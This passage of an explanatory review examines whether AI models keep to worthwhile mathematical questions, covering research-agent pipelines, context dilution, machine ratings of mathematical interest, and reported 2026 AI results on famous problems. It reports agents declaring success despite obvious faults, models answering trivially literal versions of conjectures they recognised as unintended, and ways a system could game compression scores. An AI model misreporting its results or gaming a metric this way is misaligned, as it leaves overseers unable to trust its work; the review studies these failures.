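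The evaluation agent did detect the change, reporting that the method's name no longer fitted the algorithm. It also pointed out that the experiment had not tested the hypothesis, since the new method and the one it was supposed to beat both scored almost perfectly. In another failed attempt, it found that the standard method used for comparison was performing 95 per cent below its established level. This is some evidence that a model can detect drift by comparing results with the original plan, although here it did so only after the experiments had gone wrong.

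At other times the agents declared success despite obvious faults. Trehan and Chopra traced this partly to the agents reading reports written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. In the successful project, some faulty output went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

The successful project also changed its question. It began as an attempt to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) by measuring how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. When this worked badly, the revision agent proposed studying why it failed. Researchers often make changes like this, and they need not count as drift. The new question was written down, so people could judge whether it was worth answering, whereas Claude Code had dropped the tree search from a project that was still supposed to be testing it.

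The study is too small to show how often drift occurs. Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, observed the failures without measuring their frequency, and used models from 2025. People also ended most of the failed experiments and toned down the final paper's claims, so the pipeline was not fully autonomous.

### Several problems in one query

The agents in this pipeline also lost track of earlier decisions as files accumulated. The writing agent relied on recent results and neglected the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) studied a related effect in mathematics under more controlled conditions.

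One study used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A model had to solve several unrelated problems in sequence within a single query, and only its last answer counted. By then, its context was full of its own reasoning about the earlier problems. The researchers tested five open-weights models, which anyone can download, with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. All five became less accurate on the last problem. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 kept more of their accuracy, but the cost of running them limited their test to sequences of four problems.

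Golikov and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. To compute the next token, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add to 1. The researchers measured these weights in some of the open-weights models while the models solved the fourth problem. In the middle and late stages of the computation, between 10 and 16.5 per cent of the weight went to the three earlier problems, which were irrelevant.

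This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the misplaced weight caused the mistakes. Some failures may have happened simply because the model ran out of tokens. An answer counted as wrong if the output reached 128,000 tokens, and a model that had already solved several problems had fewer tokens left for the last one.

Losing track of a question is a different fault from choosing a poor one. In this experiment, people chose the problems and stated them in the prompt, so the models only had to solve them. Golikov and colleagues suggest that a model should summarize and clear its earlier reasoning between steps, or pass steps to separate agents. This could help a model return to a clearly stated problem and solve it more reliably, but it would not help the model judge whether the problem is worth solving.

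The two faults could combine in a long run. Suppose a model spends several days proving lemmas for a conjecture. If it loses track of why it needed them, it has to decide again which ones matter, and if its taste is poor, it may pursue whichever is easiest to extend. Restating the conjecture at the start of each new context would reduce this risk. But a system that has to find its own conjectures has none to restate at first, so it depends on its own judgement from the beginning.

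## Can a machine judge which mathematics is interesting?

A system that has to find its own problems needs a way to tell interesting mathematics from dull mathematics. It could use a language model's judgment or calculate a score from the mathematics itself. Researchers have tried both and have begun to compare the results with what people choose.

### Rating competition problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with two groups of people. The first group was 63 people with some college mathematics, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers took eight problems from American school competitions, wrote a variant of each, and added two control problems, including "What is 28 + 13?" Each person spent at least a minute thinking about each of ten problems, then rated how interesting and how difficult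 they were from 0 to 100. The second group was 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who judged past Olympiad problems and said how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, mattered to them.

On average, the models agreed with the Prolific group quite well. R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's averages account for, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 and was highest for models from Mistral. When the researchers split the people into two halves, R² between the halves was 0.72, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.87. The best models therefore predicted a group's average about as well as another group of people would. This result is encouraging, but it rests on at most 18 problems.

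Averages can hide disagreement. If half the people rate a problem 20 and the other half 80, a model that always answers 50 gets the average right but is 30 points away from everybody. Mishra and colleagues therefore also measured how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move to match another set. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which are much better at solving problems, were 21.2 and 21.9 points away. Pooling the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1.

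The Olympiad contestants also varied in how much they cared about each quality of a problem, from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers per quality when the researchers asked them 50 times. This isn't obviously a fault, since a single mathematician with settled taste would probably also repeat the same answer if asked 50 times. But a system that relied on one such judge could end up with a rather narrow range of problems.

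More worryingly, ratings of interest and difficulty were closely related for the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their R² was 0.9 or higher, compared with an average of 0.47 for a typical person. A model that more or less equates "interesting" with "hard" would have roughly the preference that led to contrived problems in self-play.

Mishra and colleagues then had three of the models write competition problems and discarded the invalid ones by hand. New participants, who did not know where the problems came from, gave each model's problems an average rating of about 59 to 63. So models can write problems that people find reasonably interesting, but they were much worse at picking out the best ones. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11), and the models that had done well on human-written problems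 did no better here than the others. The sample was too small to rule out a considerably higher correlation, and there was less variation to detect because every problem was meant to be interesting. Even so, this result matters more for drift than the good agreement on human-written problems, because a model working alone has to judge its own problems.

The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. Competition problems are a small and unusual part of mathematics, and neither group consisted of research mathematicians, who may well find different things interesting. The models are also old, since the newest was GPT-5, from August 2025.

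### Learning a score by rediscovering a textbook

A language model's judgment is hard to inspect. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* describes a search for a more transparent alternative, a short Python program that scores how interesting a mathematical concept is.

The program guides an environment called FERMAT, which builds up a theory from a few starting definitions, such as zero, equality and the function that adds 1. At each step, the system applies a rule to what it already has. Nine rules make new definitions and four make conjectures, which a theorem prover called Z3 tries to settle. One rule adds "there is" to a relation, turning "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which is the definition of "x divides y".

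Most sequences of rules lead nowhere, so the system needs a score to decide what to build on. A method called EvoAbstract finds one in several steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes candidate scoring programs.
2. Each program guides FERMAT through 16 short runs.
3. The program earns a point for every item it reaches on a list of known mathematics. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.
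4. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the programs that earned the most points, and the cycle repeats. Every eight rounds, it also extracts useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT reached in a 60-second run of number theory:

| Score that guided the run | Starting from zero, equality and adding 1 | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
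| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Preference for concepts that take few steps to build | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Programs that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Evolved programs, without reusable pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved programs, with reusable pieces | 9.6 | 24.0 |

When the system started from basic arithmetic, the evolved programs did far better than any hand-written score. They led it to powers and prime numbers. AM had also reached primes, but with heuristics Lenat wrote himself. The reusable pieces made little difference to the total, though they made the programs easier to read.

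However, 24 items is only 13 per cent of the list, and few of them were conjectures. The best programs also scored equality too highly. It is very useful at the start of a run, but the system kept returning to it and produced many redundant or empty statements.

More fundamentally, this experiment can't reward originality. A concept earns a point only if it is on the list, so a profound new idea counts the same as a pointless one. The search therefore finds scores that lead back to elementary number theory. Such a score might also work in unfamiliar mathematics, but it could just as easily undervalue mathematics that develops differently. The paper presents its method as a starting point and suggests connecting FERMAT to provers such as Lean, which would open up more subjects but not change what earns a point.

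### Compression as a measure of value

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) propose scores that need no list of approved results. They argue that the mathematics people value is the part that good definitions can shorten. Their oldest example is the way we write numbers. If the only symbol is 1, writing 999 takes 999 symbols. With names for ten and a hundred, it takes 27 symbols, nine each for the hundreds, tens and ones.

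Definitions do the same for theorems. In an invented example, spelling out "prime" takes 20 basic symbols. The word appears twice in a theorem's statement, alongside 10 other symbols, and ten times in its proof, alongside 100 others.

| | Length with the definition | Length spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 12 | 50 |
| Proof | 110 | 300 |
| Total | 122 | 350 |

The definition takes about 20 symbols to state, and it only has to be stated once. It shortens this theorem by 228 symbols, and 50 theorems like it by 11,400 in total.

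Aksenov and colleagues define two scores from these lengths. *Reductive compression* is the total length spelled out divided by the total length with definitions, here 350/122, or about 2.9. It is high when definitions shorten the text a lot. *Deductive compression* is the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, both with definitions, here 110/12, or about 9.2. It is high when a short statement needs a long proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem does.

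The savings become enormous when definitions build on other definitions. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, each extra layer roughly doubles the length of an entry with every definition spelled out, while the length that people write stays about the same. One entry in algebraic geometry would take about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols. Aksenov and colleagues argue that formal mathematics as a whole can't be shortened this much. For example, a statement that some large logical formula has no solution is easy to write down, but mathematicians believe that its shortest proof is usually exponentially long, whatever definitions they use.

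This is a plausible account of where worthwhile mathematics lies. It is much less clear whether the scores can identify worthwhile individual theorems. Mathlib includes the lemma that zero is infinitesimal, which depends on an elaborate construction of infinitely small numbers. The lemma takes 8 tokens to write and about 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols to write out in full, so its reductive compression is about 4.5 × 10³⁰, though it has almost no content. Aksenov and colleagues recognize that entries like this add little themselves, and that the score may push a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

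They also explain how a machine could exploit deductive compression. One example is the theorem that a certain formal system contains no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. If the system is consistent and rich enough, any proof of this theorem within it has length at least a fixed multiple of √k. A short expression can name a huge k, so a short statement can require an arbitrarily long proof. Changing k then gives an endless supply of high-scoring theorems that hardly anybody wants.

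They respond by taking account of what each theorem supports, using a method based on PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. An imaginary walker moves around the library. At each step, the walker either goes from a theorem to something used in its statement or proof, or jumps to a random entry, with a preference for entries that score highly on compression. An entry's final score is the share of time the walker spends there. The walker often visits a theorem that supports a lot of other valuable mathematics, but reaches an isolated curiosity only by jumping.

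This only partly solves the problem. If one curiosity has an extremely high compression score, nearly all the jumps will land on it. Aksenov and colleagues expect they will have to tune the method to prevent this. A system that writes its own library could also raise a theorem's score by citing it in many others, much as people once built networks of web pages to influence Google's rankings.

Li and colleagues used the same model of definitions for their example in which a generator needs no trivialities. But Aksenov and colleagues leave the question of how well the scores match human judgments to later work.

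### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, made a comparison of this kind using theorems that mathematicians had already picked out in Mathlib, rather than collecting ratings. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file, curators compile lists such as "100 theorems", and some theorems have names. For each of these signals, Gangloff measured how often a score ranks a picked-out theorem above an ordinary theorem from the same subfield. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score that always ranked the picked-out theorem higher would give 1.

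| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Language model's rating of the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Combination of measurements of the statement and proof | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| That combination and the language model's rating | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

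The ratio of proof to statement is very close to deductive compression. It contains information about what mathematicians value, but it is a poor measure by itself. Later use was an even worse measure, and adding it to the combined measurements made no difference. This is mildly discouraging for the PageRank idea, though Gangloff did not test that method.

The combined score gives more weight to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, especially if the proofs rest on a long chain of earlier results from several subfields. The weight given to drawing on several subfields fits Shor's view that links between fields are a sign of worthwhile mathematics. Taste was also largely shared. A single set of weights kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the combined score's advantage over guessing, whichever signal Gangloff used. Algebraists and analysts did not seem to have different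 preferences, though individual authors had small, consistent preferences of their own.

But these weights miss some kinds of value. Many of the named results in Metamath, another formal library, are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. Mathematicians use and teach them constantly, but their proofs are short and depend on few other results. The weights from Mathlib ranked these laws below ordinary theorems more often than not.

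The language model in the table was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. It did better when it was also given the proof, and then beat the combined measurements on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to its knowledge of the standard results that appear in courses and surveys everywhere. That knowledge helps with recognizing classic theorems but is unlikely to help with theorems that nobody has taught yet.

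People had already judged every theorem in this comparison worth adding to Mathlib. A system working alone is more likely to have to choose among many similar statements, most of them pointless. To imitate this, Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write duller versions of each, including special cases, weaker statements and needless generalizations. Some of the measurements depended on the surrounding text in the file, which people had written to lead up to the real theorem. Without those measurements, the combined score ranked the real theorem first in only 33 per cent of the groups, against 21 per cent for a random choice. Training on some types of dull variant did not carry over to others.

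In a version of the test without the most trivial variants, the language model chose correctly in 45 per cent of groups, against 26 per cent for a random choice. It still chose a dull version more than half the time. This result and the poor agreement on model-written problems in *A Matter of Interest* suggest that these judges are weakest on the material that an unsupervised system would mostly produce. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

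### Judging what will prove fruitful

A judge could agree with mathematicians about every existing theorem and still be bad at predicting which new ideas will be fruitful. A research programme depends most on this predictive kind of taste, which is harder to test because it may take years to find out whether an idea was fruitful.

Gangloff repeated the Mathlib test on the definitions that contributors list as the main ones in each file. Measurements of the definition itself scored 0.61 and the language model scored 0.55, barely above guessing. Later use scored 0.68, although it had added nothing for theorems. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them do afterwards, which neither the measurements nor the language model could predict. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system should keep new definitions provisionally and see which ones it uses. This only works if the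 system can already judge theorems. Otherwise, it could keep a definition because it is useful for trivial ones.

One line of research tries to define interest as a prediction. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) proposed rewarding a program for progress in compressing what it observes. The program would get no reward for anything it can already compress, or for pure noise, which it can never compress, so it would concentrate on things it can't compress yet but soon could. However, it can only find out how much progress is possible by trying to make it.

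Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress in compressing data predicts future progress. They prove that it does, under certain assumptions about which objects are likely to occur, and that the recency of the last improvement matters most. If g is the gap since that improvement, measured on a theoretical scale, the chance of any further improvement is roughly 2⁻ᵍ, or about 1 in 8 for a gap of 3 and 1 in 1,000 for a gap of 10. They tested this by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. On average, the longer a program's output had gone without a shorter description being found, the less further compression there was.

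This suggests that a system working on mathematics should pursue whatever has recently led to progress and drop whatever has stalled. That would be a sensible way to avoid wasting effort, but it sounds a lot like von Neumann's line of least resistance. In the theory, the size of past improvements hardly matters as long as they are not tiny, so a steady series of modest gains from easy variations could look as promising as a major breakthrough. A difficult problem that takes a long time to show any progress would look hopeless.

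Herrmann and Schmidhuber anticipate part of this objection, namely that the theory considers only the pattern of progress and ignores what the object is about. They reply that knowledge of a subject amounts to better assumptions about which objects are likely, and that an experienced system might predict that a mathematical proof will yield steady progress over many steps. This is reasonable, but the system would then need to identify which areas of mathematics are deep, which is close to the original question. They also doubt that language models can supply the answer, because a model trained on human writing may predict what people would want to learn next but may not be able to distinguish a promising direction from a dead end in areas people have never explored.

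Gangloff tested foresight directly by using the combined score, based only on the curated lists as they stood at a certain date, to predict later additions. The median theorem that curators added over the next two and a half years ranked above about 87 per cent of the candidates, and the language model did better still. But most of these theorems were already famous outside Mathlib, so the test mainly measured how well each method predicted what curators would get round to adding.

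A better test was to predict which results in research papers from 2010 to 2018 later papers would cite. The language model scored 0.59, or 0.60 when combined with the measurements. Gangloff also made a prediction from the authors' own choices, such as which results they stated in the introduction, and this scored 0.63. All of these scores are only slightly better than guessing. The 0.63 may not reflect the authors' foresight, because readers are more likely to notice and cite a result in the introduction.

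Since these papers are old, the language model might have learned from its training data which results became well known. Gangloff tested this on 1,418 papers that appeared after the model's release. The model was slightly better at identifying the results that authors put in their introductions than it was on the older papers, so memory doesn't seem to explain its agreement with authors. The newer papers are too recent for a similar check on citations.

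## What models do with open problems that people supply

When a person gives a model an open problem, the model does not have to choose what to work on, but it still has to keep to the problem, solve it, and answer the question that people meant to ask. In 2026, models did this for some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Famous problems from May to November 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's researchers had been evaluating an unreleased model on open problems. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that polynomial maps meeting a certain condition have polynomial inverses. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil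 Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that Claude Fable 5 worked on it.

The ten advances followed on 1 August and came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, which is roughly a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. In his blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) judged from talks he had attended that whether such groups exist had been one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

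On 8 September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that the effort involved more than 10,000 agents, took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

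Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October and three more major claims on 26 October. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes an interview in which Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, called this the biggest thing that had ever happened in mathematics.

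These results differ in how thoroughly anyone has checked them:

| Result | Announced | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| The unit distance conjecture is false | 20 May | Nine mathematicians have verified the disproof |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | 19 July | Several independent mathematicians have verified the counterexample |
| OpenAI's ten results | 1 August | OpenAI has released Lean versions, and Gowers treats the two he discusses as solved |
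| A Navier–Stokes flow can develop a singularity | 8 September | OpenAI has released a Lean version, and the proof appears correct, but in November experts had yet to vet it fully |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Claimed, with the model's output released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists, in the mathematical sense | 26 October | Claimed, but OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it |
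| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Several proof checkers accept the proof, but the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function govern how prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have real part ½. Mathematicians have since proved many results that assume he was right, so the question is clearly relevant.

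Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Their statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives as much attention to the formal statement of the problem as to the proof. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers isolated that version in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This check guards against the kind of fault found in the Lean version of Erdős Problem 507.

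Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He also confirmed a generalized version covering a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Mathematicians will take longer to accept the proof. Alpöge says that he has not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that by 25 November the proof had passed extensive automated checks and researchers had begun to write shorter versions. The proof is almost certainly correct, but people cannot yet say much about what they can learn from it.

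Alpöge chose the problem and part of the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes a letter in which he says that he had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of his examples concerns Stepanov's older argument, which settled an analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov used multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to do so with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

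Finding such a step takes something like taste, and a proof this long must involve many decisions about which ideas to pursue. But the hypothesis provided a fixed standard for all those decisions, because an intermediate result was worth having if it brought the proof closer. Lean could confirm when the proof was complete.

The result still rules out the crudest version of the drift argument, that a model cannot keep to relevant mathematics for long. It does not test the more careful version, that a model drifts without correction, because Alpöge was there to correct the model.

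### The question as written and the question as meant

People disagree about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answers the question. The proof adds an external force to the equations, which the Clay Institute's wording allows, so the problem as written is solved. Many experts, however, think of the problem without the force, and some mathematicians may regard the solution as a loophole. Scientific American reports that it is unclear whether anyone can extend the proof to the case without the force.

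This resembles problem substitution, but it is unclear whether the model chose the easier version by itself. Scientific American notes that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the forcing approach. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, and they alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

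A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a second mismatch, between the argument in OpenAI's paper and OpenAI's Lean code. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the Lean check probably supports the theorem, but it does not verify the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to read.

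An earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis shows more about how a model works with little guidance. In August, Anthropic reported asking an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing result about the percentage of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Along the way, 650 ideas failed, and 60 subordinate copies of Claude vetted the approaches. According to Scientific American, the people in charge did little more than encourage Claude with phrases such as "keep going".

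After 650 failures, the system had moved only as far as a neighbouring question that mathematicians also care about. That is mild evidence against the idea that small departures always accumulate, though this was one run, and Anthropic publicized it because it had succeeded. No one presented the new result as the original target. Claude recommended that a number theorist check the findings, and Anthropic called them an "unintended byproduct". The system came no closer to answering the original question, and James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw no way for any of the approaches to deal with the hypothesis itself.

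### Problems that nobody picked for success

A list of solved problems does not show how often models fail. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, made this point about the ten results of August. OpenAI said that solving each problem had taken less than $2,000 worth of tokens, but it did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Samples chosen before anyone knows the outcome are better evidence of how often models fail, and several groups have now published such samples.

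#### 700 Erdős problems

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, the 700 problems marked open in Bloom's Erdős database. Aletheia has three parts, all based on Gemini. The first writes a solution in ordinary language, the second looks for flaws, and the third revises the solution. This cycle repeats until the second part approves a solution or the attempts run out.

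Feng and colleagues made checking a separate step because a model could then recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer seem justified.

Aletheia resolved four of the open questions by itself, or about 0.6 per cent of the 700. Feng and colleagues rate the novelty of three of these solutions as negligible and the fourth as minor. They describe most of the open problems they solved as "quite elementary", even though these had gone unsolved for decades. They did not rate another, Problem 397, because it was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for the Chinese olympiad team.

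An "open" label is weak evidence that many people have tried a problem. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers had to retract a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, because it had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems site, explained that "open" on the site means he does not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

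A minor result can still lead to further research. The fourth solution, to Problem 1051, prompted a generalization that became a research paper. In separate work, Aletheia calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry that three mathematicians had been unable to determine in general. Its solution used methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to them. Shor regarded roughly this kind of connection between fields as a sign of worthwhile mathematics, though the mathematicians had supplied the question.

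#### 200 conjectures from recent papers

Erdős problems are unusual, so *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample from ordinary research. The researchers started with 3,030 conjectures in recent preprints and filtered out those that did not seem to be open or came from outside mathematics. They then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each.

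OpenAI models attempted the conjectures in up to three passes. GPT-5.6 Sol went first. The conjectures it left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro, along with the earlier attempts. The typical cost was between $0.41 and $1.71 per conjecture in each pass.

| | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 49 | 33 |
| Second pass | 15 | 11 |
| Third pass | 6 | 11 |
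| Total | 70 | 55 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A new copy of the same model then reviewed each answer and upheld 84 per cent, or about 105. Jenne and colleagues looked through these reviews for obvious problems, but no experts verified the answers. A model may well miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so the number of correct answers could be considerably lower.

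Some of the counterexamples were almost certainly not what the conjectures' authors had in mind. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with only one point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". In several answers, the model noted that the example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, then suggested amendments that would rule it out. Jenne and colleagues suspect that some of the amended conjectures were what their authors had meant.

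If they are right, the models could sometimes tell what the intended question was and still answered the easier one. The experiment allowed this because the prompt asked for a proof or a refutation, and only unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass, so a literal counterexample ended the work on that conjecture. Sending the amended version back to the model might have worked better. The literal answer can still be useful, since an author would probably want to know about a missing condition.

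The models also tended to drift towards reading the literature. In the first pass they could search the web, and the typical attempt made 18 search calls. Some answers seemed more about the literature than the problem, so Jenne and colleagues turned off web search for the later passes. The prompt had asked for citations, which probably encouraged the focus on literature.

The reviewing model classed about 60 per cent of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. The rest were standard constructions. The surviving counterexamples from the third pass were mostly less routine. This suggests that many published conjectures are fairly easy to refute, and that an easy refutation often reflects how carefully someone wrote the conjecture more than the mathematics behind it.

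#### Conjectures about integer sequences

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* had no independent check of correctness. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) used problems whose solutions a proof checker can verify: 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. Google DeepMind researchers had already translated the conjectures into Lean. A model had $50 to prove or disprove each conjecture.

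The software locked each statement, so a model could not redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, but some of the original Lean statements may have been wrong.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, or 30 per cent. A second checking program rejected its solutions to five of these because of a defect in the Lean versions, but accepted solutions to two others that the first program had run out of resources to check, bringing the total to 144. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate harness made a difference to the models' success.

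Adamczewski says that the significance of these conjectures is uncertain. For 47 per cent of them, the database entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent. People had still filtered them for interest, because volunteer editors reject contrived or uninteresting sequences. The DeepMind researchers had also asked Gemini to choose, from a list of 2,649 conjectures, 500 that were interesting, not famous and suited to automated proof.

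The success rates in the three samples are not comparable, because the problems, models and standards of checking all differ. Aletheia used a model from November 2025, while the models that Jenne and colleagues tested came out in 2026. Still, the samples together suggest that models can now settle a substantial share of minor conjectures at little expense. The best evidence for this is *OEIS Open*, where Lean checked the answers, though it does not show how many of those answers anyone already wanted.

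### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release includes both famous problems and a set that is closer to a sample of unsolved problems. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the company had run out of mathematics tests hard enough for its models, so its team compiled new sets of unsolved problems from demanding areas of research. OpenAI gave about 4,000 of these to an unreleased model. In the prompt, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), it told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

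The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems it received. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so this figure is probably an underestimate. The company did not identify the problems that the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot check whether it did worse on any particular kind.

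Formal proofs accompany 127 of the solved problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised people to treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model.

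Many mathematicians were sure that the problems mattered. One manuscript claims a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, said that a person who proved this would deserve an instant Fields Medal. Steven Strogatz singled out a result on multiplying large matrices. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n, and the new result lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Isaac Kim, who works on quantum information, found a "shocking list" of problems from his own field.

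These are mathematicians' judgements about results in pure theory, and they don't establish whether the results are useful in practice. According to one summary of the release in *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody had yet found a case where the new matrix multiplication method was faster in practice.

Other mathematicians criticized the release, but mostly for reasons other than the importance of the problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes one who found a favourite problem among those solved and tried to read the solution. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin" because he could not understand it. In September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists had published an open letter warning that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing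 new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by early October.

An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had also asked AI companies to stop testing private models on advanced problems. The group described the October release as the beginning of understanding the work rather than the end.

Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues that mathematicians pose problems less for the answers than because the problems "represent interesting journeys" (quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*, 2026). People who struggle with a problem may invent tools and find questions nobody had thought of, whereas AI models "just skip to the end".

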